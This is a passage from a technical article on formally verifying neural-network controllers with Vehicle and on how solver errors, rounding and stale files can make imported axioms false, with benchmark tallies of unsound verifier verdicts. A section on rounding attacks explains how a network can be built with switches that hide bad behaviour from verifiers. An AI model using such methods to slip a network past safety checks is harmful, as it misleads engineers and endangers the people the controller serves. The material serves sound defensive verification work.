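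Rounding can also make the compiler's algebra wrong. Daggitt and colleagues state that their algorithm is sound for floating-point numbers if its equation solver is, but the usual rules of algebra do not always hold for such numbers. Suppose a reading is a = 0.00000001 metres. In 32-bit arithmetic, a + 4 rounds to exactly 4, so the network's input x₀ = (a + 4)/8 is 0.5. The compiler calculates the reading from this input as a = 8x₀ − 4 and gets 0. If the specification contained the condition a > 0, the query would exclude this input, although a valid reading produces it.

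For the car, an error of this size is far smaller than a margin of 0.01. But it means that writing `float32` in the VNN-LIB query is not enough to make the result exact, because the compiler may have derived the constraints with real-number algebra even if the solver handles 32-bit arithmetic exactly.

Larger errors arise when engineers reduce a network's precision after verification so that it fits on small hardware. Suppose this changes the controller's response to the current reading x from −2x to −1.9x. At a reading of 3.25, the output changes by 0.325, more than 30 times the margin of 0.01. Engineers should therefore reduce the precision before running the solver, and run it on the resulting file, if the solver supports reduced-precision networks.

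### What the hashes detect

Once the queries and the axiom agree, they must also stay consistent with the files on disk. `vehicle validate` detects a network retrained after the solver run, but it can miss other changes.

According to an earlier version of Vehicle's manual, the cache contained the text of the specification, the verdict, the parameter values, and the hashes of the networks and datasets. The current cache index also contains a hash of the specification file. According to the current manual, validation fails if someone moves or renames the specification, but the manual's description of the rehashing step mentions only networks and datasets. An engineer who relies on Vehicle to notice an edited specification should test whether the installed version does so.

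The hashes do not protect the exported statement. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues pointed out that a careless or malicious user could edit the type of `safe` in the Agda file without Vehicle detecting the change. Vehicle stored a hash of that file, but an Agda macro could not identify the file it was running in, so Vehicle could not check that file against the hash. They hoped a change to Agda would solve the problem.

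The current manual does not list the exported file among the cache's contents, and the macro passes only the cache's location. If someone changed the bound in `safe` from 1.25 to 0.25, the macro would therefore have no record to compare it with, and Agda would accept a stronger bound that the solver never verified.

Exporting the specification again and comparing the two files closes this gap:

```
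vehicle validate --cache car-result
vehicle export --target Agda --cache car-result --output fresh/CarSpec.agda
diff fresh/CarSpec.agda CarSpec.agda
```

The last command prints any difference between the new file and the one that the safety proof imports. A build system can run all three commands whenever someone changes the project. This is particularly useful for Isabelle, where, according to Vehicle's manual, the user must keep the exported file up to date. It also avoids a problem with Agda, which may skip the macro when only the network has changed. The comparison cannot reveal an error in the compiler, since the same version would make the same error again.

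The cache also needs protection. Vehicle's manual lists no hashes for the queries, the plan that combines their answers, or the file with the verdict. Someone who can edit these files may be able to change the result without changing the files Vehicle checks. The manual also describes successful validation only as matching hashes, so the engineer should open `safe.vcl-result` and confirm that the verdict is true. The manual's list also omits the solver's version and options, which are worth recording separately because they determine which results are in doubt if someone later finds a bug in the solver.

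### Changes during a solver run

The network file can also change while the solver is running. Vehicle loads the file from disk repeatedly, and its current manual warns that `vehicle verify` does not detect changes during the run. An earlier version of the manual adds that such changes may make the result unsound.

The car's two queries show how this can happen. Suppose the old network always produces δ = 2, and between the queries a training program replaces it with one that always produces δ = −2. Marabou runs the first query on the old network, finds no value of δ at or below −1.25, and returns UNSAT. It runs the second query on the new network, finds no value at or above 1.25, and returns UNSAT again. Vehicle combines the two verdicts and reports that the property holds, although both networks violate it.

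`vehicle validate` may or may not detect this later, depending on when Vehicle computed the hash and which file is on disk during validation. If the engineer compiled the queries first, the cache contains the hash of the old network, so validation fails while the new network is in place but succeeds if someone has since restored the old one. The safest approach is to copy the network to a location that no training program can write to, record its hash before the run, and check it again afterwards.

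### From the verified file to the running controller

A matching hash shows that a file on the engineer's computer is the one Vehicle recorded, but not that the car runs this file. The deployment process therefore has to compare the hash of the installed network with the one in the cache. If the process converts the ONNX file to another format for the car's hardware, the hashes will differ even if the conversion is correct, and the converter becomes part of the trusted computing base.

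The car's software must also rescale the readings with the specification's formula, (x + 4)/8, but Vehicle has no hash of the code that does this. If a programmer assumes that positions range from −5 to 5 metres instead of −4 to 4, and writes (x + 5)/10, a reading of 3.25 becomes 0.825. That is still between 0.09375 and 0.90625, so a check on the range of inputs would not reveal the mistake.

In the verified network, an input of 0.825 corresponds to a reading of 2.6 metres. In general, the network responds as if every reading were 20% closer to the centre. If the current reading is 3.25 and the previous one is 3, this shift alone adds 0.2 × (2 × 3.25 − 3) = 0.7 to δ. The network may contribute up to another 1.25, so δ can reach almost 1.95, well above the limit in the safety proof.

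To test for this, the engineer can feed the same readings to the car's software and to a reference program that applies the specification's formula and then runs the verified ONNX file. The outputs should agree within the margin the engineer left for rounding. The test readings should include both ends of the range, because the two rescaling formulas agree at 0.

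## What a false axiom does to the proof, and how to list a theorem's assumptions

If Marabou wrongly returns UNSAT, or Vehicle makes a translation error, a false axiom enters the proof assistant. Usually the proof assistant has no other facts about the network, so the safety theorem is about the wrong controller. If another fact contradicts the axiom, every statement becomes provable, including 2 = 5. The worked examples below, based on the car and the dosing device, use invented errors and do not come from Vehicle's own files.

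### A false property of an opaque network

Suppose the deployed network computes c(x, y) = y − 2x + 2.5, so δ is always 2.5, twice the limit. Suppose also that Marabou wrongly returns UNSAT for both queries, and Vehicle exports the axiom `safe`. The safety proof still succeeds, but the real car can leave the road in two steps. If there is no wind in the first step, the controller raises the velocity to 2.5, and a wind shift of 1 in the second step puts the car at position 3.5.

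The logic is still consistent, because the function y − 2x satisfies the axiom. (If the controller takes rescaled inputs u and v, the function is 8v − 16u + 4.) Suppose someone derived a contradiction from `controller` and `safe`. Replacing `controller` with y − 2x throughout the derivation, and each use of `safe` with a short proof that y − 2x makes δ zero, would give a contradiction without any imported axiom, so the proof assistant must already have been inconsistent.

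The safety theorem therefore holds for y − 2x and every other function that satisfies the axiom, but the deployed network does not satisfy it. Reasoning inside the proof assistant cannot reveal this, because the axiom is the only information it has about the network. The Rocq axiom with the missing brackets is the same kind of error.

### Two properties that no function satisfies

Now suppose the specification has another property, that the controller's output at (0, 0) is greater than 2, and the solver wrongly confirms it. The car property at (0, 0) requires |c(0, 0)| < 1.25. In Lean, with its mathematical library Mathlib, the two axioms prove that 2 equals 5:

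```
axiom controller : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ
axiom safe : ∀ x y : ℚ, |x| ≤ 3.25 → |y| ≤ 3.25 →
  |controller x y + 2 * x - y| < 1.25
axiom turns : controller 0 0 > 2

theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := by
  exfalso
  have h := safe 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
  linarith [(abs_lt.mp h).2, turns]
```

The `have` line applies `safe` to two readings of 0. The tactic `linarith`, which reasons about linear inequalities, then derives a contradiction, because the output would have to be both below 1.25 and above 2. The theorem has nothing to do with cars. An automated search for a proof of some unrelated statement could find the same contradiction, and the kernel would accept the proof.

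True statements about one network can't contradict each other, because the network satisfies them all. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one axiom is false, but not which one. Here, either `turns` or `safe` could be false. If the network outputs 2.5 at (0, 0), as in the previous example, `turns` is true and `safe` is false.

Axioms can also contradict each other without any solver error. For example, if the dosing device's axiom `safeFar` covered concentrations up to 30, it would require a negative dose at 30, which contradicts `nonNeg`. A sound solver would reject at least one of these properties for any network. But an engineer who exported both before running a solver could finish the safety proof without noticing the contradiction.

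Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, according to *Axioms*, a chapter of an earlier version of its manual. The chapter's example is a plausible law about functions on lists that contradicts Lean's standard axioms. A simple test for network properties is to find one function that satisfies all of them. A constant dose of 0.0005 satisfies the dosing device's three network axioms because it is positive, is below 0.001, and adds only about 0.00002 to the concentration. Proving this as a lemma rules out a contradiction between the imported properties, though it does not show that the real network satisfies them.

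### A false axiom about something with a definition

A single false axiom is enough for a contradiction if the proof assistant can compute the value that the axiom describes. The Rocq file for the dosing device defines kₐ as 4.5 and kₑ as 3.5, and one of Daggitt and colleagues' axioms, `Ke_n_Ka`, states that they differ. Suppose someone adapts the file by hand for another patient and changes kₐ to 3.5. The axiom now states that 3.5 differs from itself. In Lean, this would be:

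```
def ka : ℚ := 3.5
def ke : ℚ := 3.5
axiom ke_ne_ka : ka ≠ ke

theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := (ke_ne_ka rfl).elim
```

Here `rfl` is the proof that both names stand for the same number. The replacement argument for the opaque controller does not work for `ka`, because the definition of `ka` fixes its value. If the six axioms about constants were lemmas with proofs, Rocq would reject the edited file.

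A false axiom about a network can contradict the network's definition. Suppose N(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), and a solver wrongly confirms that N(x) < 0.9 for every x between 0 and 2. If the proof assistant has the definition of N, it can compute N(1) = 1 and derive the contradiction 1 < 0.9 from the imported axiom. If N is opaque, meaning that the proof assistant has no definition for it, the axiom is consistent because a function that always returns 0 satisfies it.

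If the network is defined in the proof assistant, the safety theorem is about that specific network. But a wrong verdict imported as an axiom then makes the whole logic inconsistent. Daggitt and colleagues plan to give Imandra an executable network together with the imported property, which would create this risk unless Imandra also checks the solver's evidence.

With a defined network, even a rounding error in the solver can cause a contradiction. Suppose the solver confirms a bound of 1.24 on δ, but the largest value is 1.2400001. An axiom with the bound 1.24 would then be false. The safety proof needs only a bound of 1.25, so the engineer should have the solver check 1.24 but write 1.25 in the axiom.

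### Confining the assumption in a locale

Vehicle's export to Isabelle avoids global axioms by putting the properties in a locale. A small locale with the same contradiction as above shows the effect:

```
locale broken =
  fixes c :: "real ⇒ real ⇒ real"
  assumes low: "c 0 0 < 5/4" and high: "c 0 0 > 2"
```

lemma (in broken) nonsense: "False"
  using low high by linarith
```

Inside `broken`, a user can prove anything. Ballarin's *Tutorial to Locales and Locale Interpretation* explains that a theorem in a locale follows from the locale's assumptions for all values of its parameters. Each theorem has a counterpart outside the locale, which Ballarin calls its foundational theorem and which includes those assumptions. The foundational theorem of `nonsense` is `broken c ⟹ False`, which means that no function has a value at (0, 0) both below 1.25 and above 2. This is true, so it cannot harm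 other proofs.

To remove the premise, someone has to name a function and prove that it satisfies the assumptions, which is impossible for `broken`. For the car's locale, the function y − 2x would satisfy them, and proving that it does is the consistency test described above. A false assumption about a constant, such as 3.5 ≠ 3.5, would also become a premise that nobody can satisfy.

Users of other proof assistants can write their assumptions as premises too. In *An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design*, Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in Lean, either proving each mathematical input to their theory or making it a named hypothesis. Such hypotheses do not appear in a list of axioms, so a reader must look for them in the theorem's statement.

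### Print Assumptions in Rocq

Rocq accepts an axiom if its type is correct and its name is not already in use in the module. To find out later which axioms a theorem uses, one runs `Print Assumptions` with the theorem's name. According to Rocq's *Vernacular commands*, a chapter of the reference manual, this lists the axioms, parameters and variables on which the theorem depends. Rocq's code for this looks inside finished proofs, which Rocq otherwise keeps opaque, and follows their dependencies recursively. For the car theorem, the list should include these entries from the exported file, along with any axioms that the proof takes from MathComp Analysis:

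```
R : realType
controller : InputVector -> OutputVector
safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x
```

If a theorem has no assumptions, Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command prints "Closed under the global context". The command also reports whether the theorem depends on anything that was accepted with one of Rocq's safety checks switched off, such as the check that recursive definitions terminate.

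The entry for `safe` shows the axiom's type but not the definitions it depends on, which a reader has to print separately. The list therefore would not show that brackets are missing in `normalise`, which `safeOutput` uses. It also does not show whether anyone ran Marabou.

The safety theorem for the dosing device takes the bound on the dose as a hypothesis, so `Print Assumptions` should not list `safeFar` or `safeNear` for that theorem. It would list them only for a theorem that uses them to prove the bound for the exported network.

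Newer versions of Vehicle can export `safe` as a lemma and close its proof with the tactic `vehicle_validate`. The property does not hold for every function, so the tactic must rely on some other assumption, which `Print Assumptions` should list. It is worth checking how general this assumption is, because an assumption about this one property is no worse than the old axiom, but an assumption that every proposition is true would prove `False` by itself. The same check is worth making for Vehicle's macro in Agda.

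### Safe mode in Agda

Agda's `--safe` option disables features that can make the logic inconsistent. Agda's manual lists `postulate` and `--allow-exec` among these features, and the exported car file uses both.

A safe module can import only safe modules, so Agda will not check the file containing the safety proof in safe mode if that file imports the exported specification. Safe mode does not distinguish a well-supported postulate from a false one. It also does not list the postulates that a particular theorem uses, so someone has to search the imported files to find them.

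Splitting the proof into two modules makes `--safe` more useful. One module can take the controller and its property as parameters and prove that the car stays on the road. It needs no postulates, so Agda can check it with `--safe` if the libraries it imports are safe too. A second, much shorter module imports Vehicle's file and applies the result to `controller` and `safe`. Then only this second module and its imports need a manual check for postulates.

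### Listing axioms in Lean

Vehicle does not export to Lean, but Lean's documentation on checking proofs is unusually detailed. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses directly or through other theorems. Lean's manual explains how to read the list:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | Lean's three standard axioms |
| `sorryAx` | The theorem or one of its dependencies has an unfinished proof |
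| A name that contains `_native` | The proof relies on the result of compiled code |
| Any other name | Someone declared an additional axiom |

Lean used to record every use of compiled code in a proof under one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29.0, tactics that rely on compiled code have added a separate axiom for each computation, so a theorem's axiom list shows which results its proof assumes without proof. A separate axiom for each solver verdict has the same advantage.

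The command prints only names, so the list would stay the same if someone changed the bound in `safe` from 1.25 to 0.25. The command's code may also have bugs. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat, called the command user-interface code and proposed that an independent proof checker track axioms itself.

Lean's manual recommends a tool named `comparator` for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person first writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. The tool then checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement and uses the same definitions, that its proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the configured kernels accept it. With the option `--paranoid`, those kernels include several that were written independently. An imported axiom would have to be on the permitted list, and the tool could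 not check whether the solver's verdict was right.

### Oracles and locales in Isabelle

In Isabelle, an oracle is a function that produces theorems without proof, for example from the answer of an outside program. Isabelle guarantees only that the resulting statements are well formed, and records that later theorems depend on them. The command `thm_oracles` displays this record. According to Isabelle's *added command 'thm_oracles'* (2019), the command covers all of a theorem's dependencies, including indirect ones. It also shows unfinished proofs, because Isabelle treats the placeholder `sorry` as an oracle.

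`thm_oracles` would not report the imported property of the car, since Vehicle's locale uses no oracle. Outside the locale, the property is a premise of the theorem, usually under the locale's name. One can print the definition of that name with `thm WindControllerSpec_def`, following the example in *Tutorial to Locales and Locale Interpretation*. Any global axioms a user has added need a separate search, because the documentation for `thm_oracles` mentions only oracles. Isabelle's implementation manual advises keeping such axioms to a minimum.

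### Checking axioms on every commit

Any change to a project or its libraries can add an axiom to an existing theorem. Lean's manual suggests a test that compares the current list with an expected one. For the theorem about speed limits from the beginning, with `speed` itself declared as an axiom, the test is:

```
/-- info: 'under_sixty' depends on axioms: [speed, speed_limit] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms under_sixty
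```

If the list changes, Lean reports an error.

Mian and Siddique (2026) describe a larger check in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*. They proved in Lean that no three consecutive numbers below 10¹⁴ are all powerful, meaning divisible by the square of each of their prime factors. Each time someone uploads a change, a script checks the axioms of 61 selected theorems and then of all 260 theorems in the library, in case the selection is missing one. The check fails if any theorem uses an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones.

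The final theorems also need about 46 CPU-hours of kernel computation, more than a free testing service allows, so the script uses axiom lists from an earlier build for them. Mian and Siddique have not changed the source files since that build, even to correct known mistakes in the comments, so that the lists still describe the current files.

Such scripts can fail too. In the same project, one filtered its log in a way that made a failed build look successful. Periodically adding a theorem with a forbidden axiom would show whether the check still works.

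Jing and colleagues also record the axioms of each main theorem automatically, but they check by hand whether the formal statements match the mathematical claims, which the kernel cannot do.

For the car theorem in Rocq, the automatic check can consist of a file `Audit.v`, which contains the `Print Assumptions` command, and a comparison with an approved list:

```
rocq compile Audit.v > assumptions.txt
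diff approved.txt assumptions.txt
```

This detects a new axiom but not a changed bound inside `safeOutput`. Exporting the specification again and comparing the files detects a changed bound. The script should also confirm that every network axiom on the list has a property in the verification cache whose verdict is "true".

### The trusted computing base of the car theorem

The solver's verdict takes up one line in Rocq's list of assumptions, but the complete trusted computing base is longer:

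| Component | What has to be correct |
|---|---|
| Statements | The model of the road, wind, sensor and controller software, the definition of being on the road, and the property ψ in the specification |
| Kernel | Rocq's kernel, its logic and the axioms of the mathematical libraries |
| Vehicle compiler | The queries, the exported axiom, the way the two verdicts combine, and the tensor definitions in the companion library |
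| ONNX parser | The function that the solver reads from the network file |
| Marabou and its libraries | The search algorithm, its implementation and the numerical calculations |
| Verification cache | The stored verdict, and the link between it and the network file |
| Hardware and system software | The computers, operating systems and compilers used to build and run the other components |

The list leaves out the training program and Rocq's proof-search tactics because the solver and the kernel check what they produce. A claim about an actual car also requires that the car runs the verified network and rescales its readings correctly.

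Trusted translation is a problem in other fields too. *SoK*, by Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), is a survey of the formal verification of zero-knowledge virtual machines, which produce cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. They found that these efforts rely on trusted steps to extract and model the system, and called for end-to-end proofs that can run automatically whenever the code changes.

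A bug in Rocq's kernel could let it accept a proof of any statement. A fault in the ONNX parser, Marabou or the cache can make the theorem wrong for the real car, but it cannot make Rocq inconsistent as long as the controller is opaque and some function satisfies all the axioms about it. Under these conditions, theorems in the project that do not depend on `safe` are unaffected.

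## How often network verifiers give wrong verdicts

Marabou's algorithm is sound in theory, but the program can still answer UNSAT to a query that has a solution. The cause may be a bug in Marabou or in a library it calls, or a rounding error that moves a number across a bound. A wrong SAT answer does less harm, because running the network on the reported counterexample exposes it.

Unsound verdicts are hard to count. If one solver returns UNSAT on a hard query and all the others time out, nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore either build queries with known answers or run many solvers on the same queries and look for disagreements.

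### Networks with planted counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain counterexamples that are very hard to find. The networks sort inputs into two classes. For each query, the verifier must determine whether the network's answer for one input can change when every number in that input shifts by up to a fixed amount, either 0.2 or 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues planted a counterexample by picking a random point near a corner of the permitted region and training the network to misclassify it. At the same time, they ran an attack, a search that follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, and trained the network to classify correctly every point the attack found. These two goals conflict, but two adjustments made the training work. The wrong class had to win by only 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier to find.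 The training also used the attack's results from up to 300 recent rounds. When it used only the latest round, no counterexample stayed hidden in a test on four network settings.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks much harder, using 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points and a second collection of attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that survived, which left 206 in 26 networks. In the two networks they measured, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from an input that the network classifies correctly. They also added 260 ordinary queries so that developers could not assume every answer is SAT.

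A solver that answers UNSAT to any of the 206 queries is wrong. Combining the published percentages with the number of counterexamples in each network gives these totals:

| Verifier | Queries it supported | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
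| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 | Average pooling |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | – |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | Tanh (10), vision transformers (19) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average pooling layer replaces each small block of numbers with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap or leave gaps, and when they did, it computed wrong bounds without a warning. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the fix.

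Nobody has explained Marabou's false proofs, but its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program it can call. The 2024 version made no false proofs, but the test does not show whether the fault is gone. That version does not support vision transformers, which accounted for 19 of the 29 false proofs. It supports the tanh networks but gave no verdict on any of the planted queries for them.

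Solvers had 100 seconds per query. A solver that runs out of time still passes this test, and most of the zeros in the table come from solvers that did not answer. PyRAT gave no verdict on any of its 186 queries. The 2024 version of Marabou found a counterexample for at most 21 queries and gave no verdict on the rest. The unanswered queries include all 31 about fully connected ReLU networks, the kind that controls the dosing device.

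Zhou and colleagues also measured how large a bug has to be before their benchmark exposes it. They modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to randomly discard a share of the cases that arise when the solver splits a problem. On the four networks they tried, no false proof appeared until the share reached 38 to 45%, so a solver that skipped one case in ten would have passed.

### How the competition decides who is wrong

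Since 2020, developers have entered their solvers in VNN-COMP, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. A correct answer adds 10 points, a wrong one subtracts 150, and a timeout scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a solver's score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are correct.

For most queries, the organisers don't know the right answer. If solvers disagree, the one that answered SAT has to supply its counterexample, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, every solver that answered UNSAT loses 150 points. If no participant finds a valid counterexample, every UNSAT answer counts as correct, so wrong ones go unpenalised.

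For the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team contributed queries about vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and Marabou's entry reported a proof for every one. Zhou and colleagues report that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

In 2026, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, had a similar score. It reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries and won that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. On another set of image queries, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's 200 proofs may be right, but nobody has found a counterexample to test them against. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn in the report by Ladner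 and colleagues that the benchmark may not reveal unsound solvers.

### A millionth of a unit in 2025

At the 2025 competition, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the two rounded differently. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, therefore published two sets of scores. One required an exact violation on the organisers' computer, and the other also accepted a counterexample that missed by up to 0.000001.

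The tolerance turned some accepted proofs into false ones. In the main part of the competition, the numbers were:

| Verifier | Proofs accepted without tolerance | Of these, false with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 12 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 382 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 18 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 19 |

SobolBox estimates a network's range from samples, and its developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Nobody should import them as axioms.

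The entries for NeuralSAT and CORA all come from a new version of SoundnessBench with 50 queries, each with a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported proofs for another 12, while CORA found none and reported 18 proofs. Without the tolerance, α,β-CROWN received points for its counterexamples, and the other two also received points for the proofs they reported on the same queries. Applying the tolerance lowered CORA's score on the benchmark from 180 to −2,700.

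All 19 of NNV's false proofs were on one set of image queries, and they moved it from first place to last on that set. NNV's entry included a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

The disputed counterexamples are so close to the bound that whether they count as violations depends on rounding. In the car example, verifying a bound of 1.24 when the proof needs 1.25 leaves a margin of 0.01, which is 10,000 times the tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

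### The results for 2026

The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input now has to satisfy the query exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. If the output violates the property exactly, solvers that answered UNSAT lose points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the solver that found the counterexample gets its 10 points, but no other solver is penalised. Ladner and colleagues point out that ONNX Runtime rounds too, so in borderline cases the rule gives a reproducible answer that may differ from the exact one.

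Under this rule, most of the false proofs in the 2025 table would probably have gone unpenalised, so the totals for the two years are not comparable. Eight of the 13 solvers received penalties in the main part of the 2026 competition:

| Verifier | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Source of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | Mostly sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
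| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | Mostly sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | Logic puzzles |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Image distortions (7), aircraft collision avoidance (3) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | Logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The wrong answers include invalid counterexamples, which could not lead to a false axiom. Agate's developer, for instance, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples. The published totals do not separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs, so NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers are an upper limit on the false proofs that the organisers detected.

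Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had no penalties. Vibecheck came second overall with 3,108 correct answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The "logic puzzles" in the table are a benchmark called SAT ReLU, whose answers are known in advance. It consists of 50 generated logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, each translated into a small ReLU network. A suitable input to the network exists exactly when the formula has a solution. NeuralSAT gave the correct answer on all 100 in both 2025 and 2026 but made errors on SoundnessBench in the same years, so a perfect score on one kind of network is weak evidence about another.

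Marabou, the solver that Vehicle calls, is not on the list of participants for either year. Its most recent test described here is on SoundnessBench, where Marabou's 2024 version rarely gave a verdict.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Researchers knew about rounding errors in verifiers well before the 2025 dispute. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit these errors systematically. Jia and Rinard used an efficient search to find non-robust inputs for an ordinary trained network that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had declared robust. For CROWN, an incomplete verifier, they designed a network's structure and weights to produce a false proof.

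A short calculation shows how a network can behave differently from what a solver has checked. Suppose part of it computes

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The exact result of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 binary digits of precision, so if the computer works from left to right, the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the final result is 0. If the computer subtracts the large numbers first, the result is 1. Someone who wants to hide bad behaviour can build a network that misbehaves only when the result is 0. A solver that calculates exactly, or in a different order, then examines only the good behaviour.

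*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports a test of such switches on MIPVerify, which does its calculations in 64-bit arithmetic. For networks with either of two switches that depended on the order of operations, MIPVerify wrongly verified a robust accuracy of 97%. (Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change.)

Some tools have since improved. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU, though they do not say this about GPUs. The usual method is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value stays between them. But this does not establish which calculation the deployed network performs, because an ONNX file does not fix the order in which a computer adds a long list of numbers, and different hardware may use different orders. Jia and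 Rinard concluded that a verifier has to model the rounding in both the network's calculations and the verifier's own, either exactly or conservatively.

An engineer who trains a controller in-house is unlikely to create a hidden switch by accident. The danger is greater with a network from an outside supplier, because a safety margin does not help if the switch can change the output by any amount.

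### Why the counts are not an error rate

Zhou and colleagues chose networks and inputs to make solvers fail, so Marabou's rate of 14% (29 false proofs divided by 206) is not the chance that its verdict on the car is wrong. The failures occurred only in networks with average pooling, tanh units or transformers. No solver made a false proof on the 137 queries about ReLU networks without pooling, although many gave no answer.

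The competition benchmark closest to a small controller is ACAS Xu, which covers aircraft collision avoidance. Its networks have five inputs and 300 ReLU units, while the dosing device's network has five inputs and 192 hidden units. In both 2025 and 2026, solvers found counterexamples to 47 of the 186 properties, and at least four solvers proved each of the other 139. This suggests that established solvers are reliable on networks of this size. However, developers have tested their tools on these networks for years, so the results are not independent evidence of how the solvers would perform on a new network. The results also provide no direct evidence about Marabou.

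If a network fails verification, engineers usually retrain it and try again until one passes, which gives an unsound solver more chances to accept a bad network. Suppose a solver accepts every good network but also 1% of the bad ones. About one accepted network in 900 is bad if 90% of the trained networks are good, but about one in 12 is bad if only 10% are good. Training with a loss function derived from the specification, as Vehicle allows, should raise the share of good networks and so make a false axiom less likely, as well as saving time.

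### Cheap checks and the errors they miss

The most obvious way to check a verdict is to run a second solver. Because Vehicle now writes its queries in VNN-LIB, an engineer can give the same files to several solvers. If one of them returns a valid counterexample, the property is false regardless of the other results, but a timeout provides no new information.

Agreement between verifiers is weak evidence if they share the faulty component. On the average pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on 10 false proofs because both called auto_LiRPA. Many verifiers, including these two, also depend on Gurobi, which is involved in the suspected fault in Marabou. PyRAT encloses a network's outputs in geometric shapes and needs no Gurobi licence, so it would be a more independent check on Marabou's verdicts.

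The engineer can also search for counterexamples directly. The car's controller has only two inputs, each between −3.25 and 3.25 metres. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 metres has 651 × 651 points, or about 424,000, which a computer can test quickly. Each reading is at most 0.005 metres from a grid value, so if δ changes by at most 2 per metre of either reading, it differs by at most 0.02 from its value at the nearest grid point. A largest value of 1.22 on the grid would then prove the property, ignoring rounding errors. Without such a limit on the slope, the grid can miss a narrow spike, and the limit is hard to establish for a large network. For the dosing device's five inputs, even 100 values per input would require 10 billion tests. An attack based on gradients is more practical for many inputs, but SoundnessBench shows that it can miss counterexamples too.

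A deliberate spike is a useful test of the solver itself. For a small width w, the expression

relu(z + w) − 2·relu(z) + relu(z − w)

equals w at z = 0 and falls to zero at a distance of w on either side. Let z be the current reading minus 1, multiply the expression by 3/w, and add it to the output of a controller that passed. At a current reading of 1, δ is now 3 higher than before and must exceed 1.25. The car's second query should therefore be SAT, and a solver that still answers UNSAT has a bug. A timeout would show only that the modified network is too hard for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use their training method in a similar way, to plant counterexamples in whatever kind of network they want to test.

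Another test, used in ACT, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the intermediate values fall within the bounds the solver has computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug even if the final verdict is right. This test could catch an error like the one in auto_LiRPA, but not one where the solver computes correct bounds and then skips some of the cases.

A safety margin, such as verifying 1.24 for the car instead of 1.25, also protects against small numerical errors that two solvers share, but not against larger bugs.

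The checks that start from the query files cannot reveal a mistake in those files. If Vehicle wrote 0.75 instead of 2.75 in the car's first query, the query would miss some violations, and two perfect solvers could agree on UNSAT for an unsafe controller. The grid search can reveal such a mistake if the engineer evaluates δ with the formula from the specification and runs the ONNX file with the same software the car uses. It then tests the query translation and the solver's reading of the network as well, but only at the points on the grid.

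## Replacing the axiom with evidence the proof assistant can check

Running a second solver or testing the network makes a false axiom less likely, but the proof assistant still receives only a verdict. If the solver also outputs a certificate of its reasoning, and the proof assistant has the network's definition and checks the certificate, the network property becomes a theorem rather than an imported axiom.

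### A certificate for one neuron

Take a network with a single unit, f = relu(x), and the property

2f − x < 1.5 whenever −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
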